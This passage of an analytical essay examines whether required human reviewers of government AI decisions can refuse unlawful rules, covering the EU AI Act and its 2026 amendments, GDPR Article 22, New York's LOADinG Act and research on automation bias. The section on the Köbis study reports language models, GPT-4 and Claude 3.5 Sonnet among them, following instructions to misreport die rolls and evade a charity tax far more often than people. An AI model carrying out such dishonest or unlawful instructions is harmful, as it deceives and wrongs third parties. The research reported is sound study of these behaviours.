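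Nobody can show that a reviewer wrongly followed the machine without also knowing what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example about hiring. A provider states that its system selects candidates from every group at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's own standard. The employer may still judge the process fair. Neither view is decisive, because the reviewer has to apply EU discrimination law, which has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on such thresholds.

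The April rule raises the same difficulty. By the agency's standard every cut is correct, so a reviewer who approves all 500 shows no measurable bias. Knowing that people trust machines too much would not help her either, because the fault is in the agency head's instruction.

A provider that fears liability could also overcorrect by designing its system to encourage doubt, which might lead reviewers to reject many sound outputs. A tenant whose benefit a reviewer wrongly stops, against the system's correct recommendation, is no better off than one who loses it through a machine error. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may accept these human errors to keep the decision with people. The additional rejections would not necessarily be more principled, however, because a reviewer who has learned to distrust the software may override it often without ever questioning the rule it applies.

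They recommend that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies. They turned to the standards partly because they thought the EU was unlikely to amend the Act soon. The EU did amend it within a year, but left Article 14 unchanged.

### When the duties begin

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules on high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Union said it delayed the rules because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

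Articles 6, 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, which include most systems that decide about people's rights. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as a safety component in a medical device.

Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111*, the duties apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. The EU's own large databases in areas such as borders and visas have until the end of 2030.

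| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III system of a type first placed on the market or put into service from 2 December 2027 | Immediately |
| AI in a regulated product of a type first placed on the market or put into service from 2 August 2028 | Immediately |
| Older system intended for public authorities, design unchanged | 2 August 2030 |
| Older system for other users, design unchanged | No date |
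| Any of these older systems after a significant change of design | From the change |
| Component of a large-scale EU database system, in place before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

The Omnibus kept the 2030 deadline for public authorities to bring older systems into line, and those systems remain outside the rules until then. Because the rules now start later, the time between the start date and the deadline has fallen from four years to two years and eight months.

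Whether a system counts as older depends on its type and model, not on the individual copy. If one city starts using a benefits system in November 2027, another city can install the same model in 2029 and still wait until August 2030 to comply, as long as the provider has not significantly changed the design. This gives providers a reason to put a first copy into service before December 2027. Adding the April rule would probably not count as a significant change, since an agency could do it in the settings without changing the design.

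The standards that Laux and Ruschemeier hoped to influence are still unfinished. A harmonised standard translates the Act's general duties into technical requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers who follow such a standard benefit from a presumption of conformity if the Commission finds that the standard reflects the law accurately and has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that these providers have met the legal requirements the standard covers.

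The standard on human oversight is only a draft. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry by Germany's standards body, DIN, lists the draft's publication date as 7 August 2026 and says public consultation ends on 7 October. According to DIN, the draft is intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. That wording covers providers much more clearly than an agency that buys a finished product, so the standard may well repeat the imbalance that Laux and Ruschemeier criticise.

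A different standard, EN 18286, is further along and became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. It covers the quality management system that a provider must run, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents as a structured framework for AI governance. A provider can use the standard to organise its compliance work, but it doesn't specify how a reviewer should examine a tenant's file.

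### What applies in the meantime

Article 4 of the AI Act, which already applies, covers AI literacy, the knowledge staff need to use AI systems sensibly. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support its development, and the European Union added that they need not guarantee a specific level for any individual. An agency could therefore probably meet the duty by offering its reviewers an online course, even if they remembered little of it.

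Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision with adequate safeguards. A benefits agency would normally need that legal authorisation. The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, so Article 22 will continue to apply after 2027. The GDPR does not cover police work on criminal offences, which comes under a separate directive.

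In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk click "approve" on every cut and claiming that a person had decided. Case C-634/21 concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, which lenders use when they decide on loans. As Laux and Ruschemeier describe the judgment, Article 22 applies if the final decision was decisively based on the automated one, even if the person responsible had both the formal and the substantive power to decide otherwise. The court looked at the whole process of granting a loan, not only at who was formally in charge at the end.

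Suppose the housing system marks a tenant as "probably ineligible" and a clerk stops the payment. If the clerk almost always follows such marks, the mark itself may be the automated decision, and the agency then needs a law that permits it. Rubber-stamping triggers additional safeguards under OPM's hiring guidance in the United States, and under the GDPR it can make the decision unlawful unless an exception applies.

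The judgment also limits how far complying with the AI Act helps an agency satisfy Article 22. In 2021 the EU's data protection authorities suggested in a joint opinion that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for the right in Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier disagree, in light of the SCHUFA judgment. An agency could buy a well-designed system, assign trained reviewers with full authority, warn them about automation bias, and still make automated decisions if the reviewers in practice follow the output. The AI Act regulates the system's design and the arrangements for oversight, whereas the SCHUFA test depends on what determined the decision. A system outside the AI Act can therefore still come under Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier think SCHUFA's own scoring system is probably not an AI system as the Act defines it.

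That could help the April tenant if the agency put the unlawful rule into ordinary code, outside the AI component. But Article 22 has the same problem of proof as the awareness duty. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the required degree of human involvement remains unclear, and that an outsider can rarely prove that a person really made a decision. The tenant sees a letter with a clerk's name on it, but the time stamps that might show a four-second approval are on the agency's servers.

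Article 22 also regulates how an agency reaches a decision, not whether the rule behind it is lawful. Suppose the clerk spends an evening on the tenant's file, confirms that the tenant appealed in November, and stops the payment because the April rule requires it. A person has then made the decision, so Article 22 gives the tenant no ground to object. She would have to challenge the rule itself in court.

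## The case that a required reviewer keeps a point of refusal

Whatever their gaps, these rules put a person back into a process that might otherwise run without one, and many of the groups that commented on them considered that essential. When OMB published its draft of M-24-10, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2023), a digital civil liberties group, welcomed its provisions for human consideration and opt-outs. CDT traced these safeguards to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House published in 2022. In its response to the final text, EPIC listed a duty to give people a prominent way to choose a human decision-maker among the improvements.

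Because the draft already provided for human review, campaigners focused on making the safeguards harder to remove. CDT's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum* summarises the requests of nine organisations, including EPIC and the ACLU. These groups wanted a strong presumption against waivers, some safeguards that no agency could waive, and an oversight body outside the agencies.

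New York State United Teachers (NYSUT), a public-sector union, made a related case when it supported a state bill on government AI as a way to protect the role of public employees. NYSUT (2025) warned that AI could become the "sole decision maker" for services and aid that millions of New Yorkers use.

These groups cared mainly about accountability, jobs and fairness to the person affected, not about officials who refuse orders. But their demands also support an argument that required review preserves a veto.

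### From a reviewer to a veto

If the law requires a reviewer, an unlawful order has to pass at least one person. If any one official has a 95 per cent chance of complying, the figure invented earlier, then requiring one reviewer to approve the whole order lowers its chance of success only from 100 per cent to 95. The gain is larger when the order needs many reviewers. If twenty clerks must each approve 500 cuts under the April rule against tenants who had appealed, and they decide independently, the chance that all twenty comply is about 36 per cent (0.95 to the power of twenty). Somebody would probably refuse, and her colleagues might hear about it even if a manager soon reassigned her files.

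The reviewer can also refuse by overriding the system. The override may be meant for correcting mistakes, but she can use it to stop an unlawful cut as well as a mistaken one. The agency can't easily allow one use and prevent the other unless it checks her reasons.

Others can also hold a reviewer to account if she signs her decisions. A court can call her as a witness, a legislator can ask her why she approved the cut, and in some cases the tenant may be able to sue her. Emil Bove had to answer Judge Ho's questions in the Adams case after he signed the motion. A clerk who expects such questions has a reason to look harder at what she signs. But she may take the blame for a rule the agency head wrote, so her signature is a safeguard only if she is free to refuse to sign.

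Finally, a person can recognise that a lawful-looking output serves an unlawful end, much as Danielle Sassoon saw what was wrong with the order to drop the Adams case. The benefits clerk may know that the agency has been losing appeals, and may guess why appellants have suddenly become ineligible. The argument holds only if she acts on that knowledge more often than a machine would.

### People and models told to cheat

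The strongest experimental support for that last step comes from psychology. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models responded to the same dishonest instructions.

In one of their studies, the task was to report ten die rolls. Each reported one paid one cent and each reported six paid six cents, so the most profitable lie was to report ten sixes. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for a person and for a machine to do the reporting for them. They then gave the instructions to 975 other people and to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Those 975 people could earn a bonus by doing what the writer wanted.

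The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that nearly everyone followed honest instructions, as did GPT-4. When the instructions asked for full cheating, 42 per cent of the people complied, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-4. About half of the people refused even though refusing cost them money.

In a second study, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35 per cent of the declared amount to the Red Cross as tax. For the test, 869 people received other people's instructions on what to declare. Of those told to declare nothing, 26 per cent complied, compared with 61 per cent for GPT-4. People and GPT-4 were both more reluctant to cheat a charity than to cheat in the first study, but the gap between them remained.

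Köbis and colleagues also swapped the instructions, giving people those meant for machines and machines those meant for people, and the difference persisted. In a further test with 55 requests for full cheating on the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 79 per cent. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about the systems an agency might buy in 2026. The case for a reviewer rests mainly on the human results, which don't depend on the model.

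Warnings reduced the models' cheating but usually did not end it. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked better than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. With that ban, most responses from every model were honest, but the people in the experiment had refused without one. Whoever writes such a ban also has to foresee the wrongdoing, and in a government agency the person who controls the system's instructions may be the one who gives the unlawful order.

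The participants' situation still differs from a required reviewer's. They read the request to cheat and would have had to tell the lie themselves. The April reviewer receives a finished output, perhaps without the rule behind it, and only has to approve it. A participant who refused lost a small bonus from a stranger, whereas she might lose her job. But an eviction is far worse than a falsely reported die roll, so she might be more willing to refuse. The studies show that many ordinary people will refuse a plainly dishonest instruction when they have little to lose, but not how often a clerk would do so at work.

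### New York's stronger version

New York tried to write the reviewer's powers into a statute. The New York State Assembly's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2024), usually called the LOADinG Act, defined "meaningful human review" as review, oversight and control by one or more people who understood the system's risks and limitations, were trained to use it, and had authority to "approve, deny, or modify any decision" it recommended or made. State agencies could not use or buy automated systems for public benefits, or for other matters that materially affected people's rights or welfare, without "continued and operational" review of this kind.

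The Act was stronger than the OMB memoranda because it had no waiver clause, so an agency couldn't exempt itself. It also covered systems that apply rules written by people, so moving the April rule into ordinary code would not have put it outside the law.

The agency would also have needed a new impact assessment before any material change that might alter the system's results, and a new ground for stopping benefits would surely alter them. At least one of the people responsible for human review had to sign the assessment. The agency then had to publish it and send it to the governor and the leaders of both houses of the legislature at least thirty days before putting the system into use. Outsiders would then have had a chance to see the April rule before any tenant lost money, although the agency could redact some information, including where the system was used against fraud.

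The signature would have been a fairly weak veto, because the agency needed only one reviewer to sign. If it employed twenty reviewers, all twenty would have had to withhold their signatures to stop the assessment. The definition also did not clearly require review before each decision. It covered decisions the system had already "made", so an agency might have argued that a supervisor who could reverse cuts afterwards was enough.

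None of this took effect. The legislature delayed the start by a year and repealed the human-review duty during that year. It then passed a weaker version and repealed that too.

| Change to the law | Human review | Ban on moving employees' existing duties to software |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Required for state agencies' use of covered systems | Covers state employees |
| February 2025 | Repealed | Kept, for AI systems |
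| December 2025 | Restored in part, for all government agencies | Extended to school districts and public universities |
| February 2026 | Repealed again | Extended to counties, cities, towns and villages |

The New York State Senate's amending bill (2025) removed both the definition and the duty, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 14 February 2025, as Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended* reported. The change seems to have confused even supporters, since NYSUT later described the February law as requiring continued human review, although its text had removed that requirement.

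A second bill from the New York State Senate (2025) restored the definition, but only within the rules on impact assessments, and left out the earlier ban on unreviewed use. When Hochul signed it in December, it was unclear whether she and the legislature had already agreed to revise it, according to Williams's *NY Gov. Hochul Signs Bill Requiring Government AI Safeguards*. Two months later, a further bill from the New York State Senate (2026) repealed the entire new article. Neither version of the duty had ever bound an agency, according to the Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*.

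The job protections survived and may do more to preserve refusal than the review rules would have. If an agency is not allowed to transfer an employee's existing duties to an AI system, the clerk who decides housing claims keeps deciding them. She knows the rule because she has to apply it, and nothing happens to the tenant until she acts.

The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, objects that these protections stop agencies from using AI for almost any task civil servants now perform, even where nobody would lose a job or pay. It argues that this makes public services slower and more expensive. These are real harms, including to a tenant who waits months for her first payment. The protections are also an incomplete safeguard against unlawful orders. They do not cover basic rule-based automation, they expire in July 2028, and no published decision has yet settled whether an agency "transfers"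 a duty when software recommends a result and a clerk approves it.

### Writing legality into the job

Even under New York's definition, one can object that a reviewer who checks only for errors would approve the April cuts. A legislature or an agency can respond by requiring the reviewer to also check whether the rule is lawful.

The New York State Assembly took a step in this direction with an Act that referred to the people who sign the impact assessment as responsible for human review "for the lawful application and use" of the system. A reviewer could have cited those words to argue that an unlawful rule was her concern. But the Act's definition of review mentioned the system's risks, limitations and functions, not the law. A statement on the Assembly's website presents the Act as protection against "potential unintended consequences" of AI. The agency head who wrote the April rule intended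 its consequences, so a reviewer would have had to stretch the Act's stated purpose to cover that rule.

A clearer job description would require the agency to show the reviewer the reason for each cut and the section of the statute that allows it. She would have to confirm both the facts and the legal basis before the payment stopped. Earlier studies by Köbis and colleagues, in which participants chose how to instruct a simple program to report die rolls, give some support for making the reason explicit. About 75 per cent stayed honest when they had to specify which number to report for each roll, compared with about 15 per cent when they could set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit. An agency head who can tell a system to "reduce spending" may never have to write down an unlawful rule, which leaves the reviewer without a rule to object to.

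Most benefits clerks are not lawyers, however, and twenty of them might interpret the same rule differently. Whether a tenant kept her home would then depend on which clerk reviewed her file, and a clerk who misread the statute could block a lawful change. One solution is to let a reviewer suspend every cut that rests on a disputed rule until the agency's legal office answers in writing. The legal office works for the same agency head and might approve the April rule. But one of its lawyers would have to sign the opinion, and the tenant's own lawyer might later obtain it.

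### What reviewers should do if the argument is right

This position makes a prediction about what happens when the rule changes. It doesn't predict that reviewers will reject outputs often. Officials rarely refused orders either, and a good system that applies lawful rules should give a reviewer little to reject.

Suppose each of the twenty housing reviewers corrects ten errors in 500 files in March, an override rate of 2 per cent. In April one of them recognises that the new rule is unlawful and rejects all 500 of her cuts, while the others carry on as before. The agency's overall rate rises to 6.9 per cent, but hers is 100 per cent. If the argument is right, refusals should cluster around particular rules, and reviewers should record legal reasons for them rather than mistakes in the file. Refusals should also be more common where reviewers see the rule, sign their decisions and act before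 the payment stops.

The position also implies that a leader with an unlawful plan will find review inconvenient and try to weaken it. New York's repeals are poor evidence of this, because the sponsor's memorandum for the first one cited concerns about unnecessary burdens on agencies, according to the Manhattan Institute.

A direct test would give working reviewers a simulated queue in which some outputs follow a rule that contradicts the statute on their screens. If they approved those outputs as readily as the lawful ones, it would seriously weaken the argument, because they would have known enough to refuse, had the power to do so, and risked almost nothing by refusing.

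## The case that the reviewer becomes a rubber stamp

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, gives reasons to expect that many reviewers would fail such a test. He collected 41 laws, bills, official guidelines and documents about risk-scoring tools, all of which describe how people should oversee government algorithms. He argues that people can't reliably do what these policies require. As a result, he says, the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those systems cause.

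His survey records what the policies require, not what they achieved. He bases the claim about human ability on experiments and field studies, including several experiments of his own. Much of this research concerns how well people judge a system's predictions. Few reviewers can tell from a file whether a defendant will be arrested again, but a benefits clerk who checked the statute could see that it conflicts with the April rule against tenants who had appealed. The evidence is therefore less direct for unlawful rules than for errors. However, much about a reviewer's job discourages the clerk from checking the statute.

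### What the 41 policies ask for

Green sorted the documents by the main demand each one makes.

| Demand | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decisions "solely" by machine, or extra rights for people subject to them | 20, all laws or bills | Article 22 of the GDPR | Agencies can add a token human |
| Human discretion | 14, of which 10 concern risk-scoring tools | Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, on its child welfare screening tool | People defer to the output, or override it badly |
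| "Meaningful" human input | 7, mostly guidance | Washington State's law on facial recognition | Nobody defines "meaningful", and the usual conditions don't work |

Some of this is out of date, because the SCHUFA judgment made token human reviewers less useful to agencies in the EU and New York's LOADinG Act defined meaningful review. But Green had already considered the Act's main conditions. He writes that officials in most high-stakes settings can already override the software, and that they tend to do so in the wrong cases. Explanations of how a system reached its result have led some people to trust the system more, even when it was wrong.

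Under British and European data protection guidance, a decision may count as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the machine too often. Green thinks this is the wrong remedy, and that officials who trust a system so little that they want frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. A clerk who rejected one cut in ten to prove her independence would do nothing about the April rule and might take benefits away from people entitled to them.

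### Deference to the machine

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A reviewer may follow the system's output despite contrary evidence, as the March reviewer does when she approves the cut even though the dates of birth differ. She may also miss a problem because the system raised no alert. The April rule makes this second mistake more likely, because an agency is unlikely to program a warning that its own rule is unlawful.

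Even a reviewer who uses her own judgment may focus mainly on what the screen shows. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and lay people gave more weight to a defendant's risk, relative to other considerations, after they saw a risk score. Participants generally didn't notice the change. Similarly, a clerk who sees "appealed: yes" on a screen might check whether the tenant did appeal without asking why anyone should lose her home for appealing.

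Automation can also weaken people's sense of control, responsibility and moral agency, according to research that Green cites. This may matter more for refusal than any error of attention, because a clerk who thinks of the cut as something the system did may not feel she has anything to refuse.

Some officials do overrule the machine, but they are not necessarily any better at recognising an injustice. Judges in several American jurisdictions have often departed from risk scores, mainly to detain people the tool recommended releasing. Green counts this against human oversight too, because these departures made detention more common and often fell more heavily on Black defendants.

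### Loss of skill

Automation may also deprive reviewers of the practice they need to do their job. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly manually. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus planes, where pilots monitor the controls more than they use them. When the plane stalled, one of them pulled its nose up, although the standard way to recover is to push it down. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. Elish reports that loss of skill may have been a main cause, though the cockpit's design and confusing alarms also contributed. She adds that automation has made flying much safer overall.

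A benefits clerk has more than four minutes, but her skill can fade too. A clerk who has decided housing claims for ten years knows the grounds on which the statute lets her stop a payment, and would probably be surprised by a new one. Her successor may only ever have confirmed or rejected marks on a screen, and might treat "has appealed" as one more code in the menu. If so, an agency that tests its reviewers soon after introducing the software will get better results than it can expect ten years later, when most of the experienced clerks have left.

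### A click to accept, a reason to reject

The design of the software can also make disagreeing more work than agreeing. The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends the next immigration action for an official to consider. Privacy International, a campaign group that has examined some of the training materials, reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. It argues that this pushes them towards accepting.

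In a freedom of information dispute decided by the UK's information regulator, the Home Office said it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting the tool's recommendations and encourages staff to reject any they consider inappropriate (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). Accepting a recommendation does not set the action in motion, because an official must still enter it in a separate casework system. The Information Commissioner accepted this explanation, but he was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold further details of the tool, not whether the review complied with data protection law.

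That account is consistent with the report about explanations. A ministry can encourage rejections and still make each one take longer. The separate entry gives an official another chance to stop, though someone who has just accepted a recommendation may complete it without reconsidering.

The two sides also disagree about how much IPIC affects. Privacy International found references in the training materials to recommendations on deportations, bail conditions and the scheme that lets EU citizens stay in the UK after Brexit. The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC only suggests which cases to work on first, and the Commissioner agreed. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, submitted to the ICO on 18 August 2025, challenges IPIC and a second tool. The ICO does not appear to have ruled on it yet.

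Suppose the housing agency used a similar design, and a reviewer needed one minute to accept a cut but six to reject it and type her reasons. In March she has 500 files and corrects ten errors, which takes her just over nine hours. In April she could accept all 500 cuts in eight hours and twenty minutes, but rejecting them all because the rule is unlawful would take fifty hours. The design therefore discourages her from refusing a whole policy much more than from correcting occasional mistakes.

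Agencies have a respectable reason for requiring reviewers to explain their overrides. If people tend to override software badly, having to give reasons should make them more careful, and Green himself lists written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides among the measures that researchers should test. Allegheny County already uses both. The explanations also leave a record, which was the most valuable part of Danielle Sassoon's refusal in the Adams case. But the agency requires reasons only from the reviewer who objects, so her nineteen colleagues who approve the cuts never have to cite the section of the statute that allows them.

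The agency could require reviewers to give reasons for every decision, but this would cost six times as much as simple approval, and tired reviewers would probably start pasting in a standard sentence. A cheaper option would be to let a reviewer write one objection to a rule and attach it to every file the rule affects.

### Blame for the last person to touch the case

Elish compares the person who oversees an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what she calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its reputation rather than the person.

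One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that should have stayed on, because the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator. The reading they used instead was misleading. Managers had also chosen not to shut the reactor down to fix a pipe that had given trouble for weeks. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error.

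Green found the same pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green concedes that the officers could have investigated properly, but the department's leaders had chosen to give them such an unreliable tool.

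In the Adams case, refusal pushed responsibility up to Emil Bove, but requiring a reviewer can shift it down to the staff who review the decisions. If a court strikes down the April rule a year later, the agency head can point out that trained staff reviewed all 10,000 cuts and that any reviewer could have objected.

A clerk who foresees that she could be blamed for approving an unlawful cut has some reason to refuse. But that blame comes late, if at all, while her supervisor may ask about her rejections the same day.

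Elish doesn't claim that every automated system has a moral crumple zone. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Investigators had traced the fault to the software before the public heard of it, and the operators couldn't see that anything was wrong. A benefits reviewer is less protected from blame because she had the file open in front of her. Elish also writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, so a court might well treat the reviewer more fairly than a newspaper would.

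### A signature without a judgment

The tenant, meanwhile, sees only the letter. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes between a person having real influence on a decision and appearing to have it. A person can have either without the other, as the housing agency's letters might show.

| | A person can change the result | No person can change the result |
|---|---|---|
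| A person appears to decide | A clerk decides the claim and signs the letter | A clerk signs the letter but cannot alter the cut |
| No person appears to decide | A clerk decides, but the letter looks automatic | The software decides and sends an unsigned notice |

They call the top right-hand case "skeuomorphic humanity". A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an older object, such as the click of a phone camera that has no shutter. Their human example is a clerk at a motor vehicle office who turns an applicant away over a technicality and has no authority to make an exception. Applicants may think a good argument could change her mind.

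A rubber-stamping reviewer does not quite fit the table, because she has the power to change the result but doesn't use it. The effect on the tenant is much the same. The letter suggests that someone looked at the tenant's case and found the cut lawful, although nobody considered whether it was.

Courts and agencies can be reassured in the same way. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk that a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion over the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that changes none is useless. The judges' discretion eased the court's worries about error and due process without making the score more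 accurate. Austria's public employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helped decide what support jobseekers received, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" for its staff.

A stamped decision may therefore be worse for the tenant than an openly automated one. An unsigned notice might prompt her or a journalist to ask who checked it, while a signature suggests that someone did. The agency can also present the approvals of twenty reviewers as twenty separate judgments that the rule is lawful, when all twenty may have followed the same on-screen recommendation. A superior who wants to carry out an unlawful order no longer has to find somebody willing to sign it, because the procedure supplies the signatures. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues add a harm to democratic debate, since voters who believe that people still make these decisions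 have no reason to ask whether they want machines to make them.

Whether these harms outweigh the benefit depends on how often reviewers refuse. Suppose that outsiders would contest an openly automated April rule half the time, and that reviewers' signatures lower this to 30 per cent. If each of the twenty reviewers independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that anyone objects, inside or outside the agency, is about 43 per cent, which is lower than the 50 per cent without reviewers. If each has a 5 per cent chance, it rises to about 75 per cent. The reviewers start to help when each has a little under a 2 per cent chance of refusing. The 30 per cent is only a guess, because nobody seems to have measured how far a signature discourages challenges.

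### Whether better design would answer the objection

A defender of human review can accept most of this and reply that it is an argument against badly designed review. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price take roughly this position in *Humans in the Loop*. They warn lawmakers against the "MABA-MABA trap" of assuming that adding a person to an automated process will combine the strengths of both. The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They want lawmakers to regulate the person and the machine as one system, and to decide which of many possible roles the person should play. An agency might want its reviewer to catch errors, explain the result to the tenant, or answer for it in court, and a clerk equipped for one of these jobs may be useless at another. If lawmakers want her to refuse unlawful rules, they have to make that part of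 the job too.

Some evidence suggests that design helps. Green acknowledges that staff overrode many of the errors made by Allegheny County's child welfare tool in one evaluation. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising what appears to be the same study, attributes the good results to staff who could consider additional information and had experience of deciding without the tool. An agency can keep providing the information, but it will gradually lose the experience unless clerks continue to decide some cases unaided.

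Another promising design requires the reviewer to record a provisional decision before she sees the software's. This would work fairly well in the April case. A clerk working from the statute would find the tenant eligible, and the software's decision would differ from hers in file after file for the same reason, so she would almost certainly notice the rule. But she would have done most of the work that the agency bought the software to avoid.

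Green accepts that research may improve oversight but doubts it can fix the problem. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own. Training reduces automation bias without removing it. He also argues that the agencies' goals conflict, because they want consistency from software and flexibility from people, and the policies rarely specify which should take priority. Solove and Matsumi (2024) likewise argue that human and machine decision-making are not readily compatible, partly because automated decisions can rely too heavily on quantifiable factors and leave out others.

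His last answer would hold even if reviewers followed every accurate output and corrected every error or bias. They would still not prevent the harm done by a system that is unjust when it works perfectly, such as one that expands surveillance. They would even make such a system harder to oppose, because the agency could point to its good quality control. The housing agency could likewise defend the April rule by citing the mistaken identities its reviewers had caught in March.

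This is a strong argument against reviewers who check only for accuracy and bias, which is how Green describes the ideal overseer. It is weaker against a reviewer who also checks whether the rule is legal, since she could reject the April cuts on the ground that the system had correctly applied an unlawful rule. But she could do little about a harsh rule that the legislature had properly enacted. Green would require agencies to show publicly, before they use a system, that it is appropriate for the decision and that their reviewers can oversee it. He does not want agencies to let the software run without a human.

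## The case for placing the check elsewhere

Green would move the main safeguard from the reviewer to the institutions that decide whether an agency may use a system at all. Defenders of strong presidential control would also place it elsewhere, relying on courts, legislatures and voters to check unlawful policy. Some legal scholars want AI systems themselves to refuse illegal instructions.

### Leaving unlawful orders to courts and voters

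If an unelected benefits clerk refuses to apply the April rule against tenants who had appealed, she puts her reading of the statute above that of an agency head who answers to an elected president. Her refusal also treats tenants unequally, because only those whose files reach her keep the benefit. If a court later finds the rule lawful, she will have paid 500 people money that the law denied them. Software would apply the rule to all 10,000 tenants alike, and one court ruling could then strike it down for all of them.

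In the United States, the constitutional version of this view is the unitary executive theory, which holds that the president alone must control everything the executive branch does. In *The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight*, law professors Bhagwat and Brownstein explain that its supporters base it on political accountability. The Supreme Court has reasoned similarly, requiring oversight by a president "chosen by the entire Nation" in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) and noting in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) that the president and vice president are the only officials elected by the entire nation. Emil Bove made much the same argument to Danielle Sassoon.

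Neither ruling was about AI, but Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, extends their reasoning to it in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture he meant as a warning. He argues that the real limit on presidents has been the difficulty of directing nearly three million employees, and that AI could remove it. Staff could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then check every memo against it. The model could even supply the president's "opinion" on wetlands permits or organic food labels, which he may never have thought about. If official decisions are legitimate because the president was elected, it is hard to say what would be wrong with this. Rozenshtein calls this the "absurd, yet logical, conclusion" of the Court's argument, which he thinks is a bad one.

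He concedes that a system that treated identical violations identically might satisfy the constitutional guarantee of equal protection better than officials do, and that it might satisfy due process if it also made fewer mistakes. But legislators set harsh penalties assuming that officials would let minor cases go. A system that pursued every visa overstay would follow the text of the law but punish far more people than Congress expected.

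Even people who share the president's complaints about officials may dislike automation as a remedy. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* agrees that the federal bureaucracy is slow, unaccountable and nearly impossible to fire but, as its headline suggests, doubts that automation will make the government easier to control.

The bigger difficulty is that this view relies on courts and legislatures to catch what officials no longer refuse to do, but courts and legislatures often learn about abuses from officials. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) point out that the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib became known because people inside the government spoke up. AI systems built to protect government secrets won't report abuses by default. They could also complete an unlawful action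 before a court could stop it, leaving the people harmed to seek a remedy afterwards.

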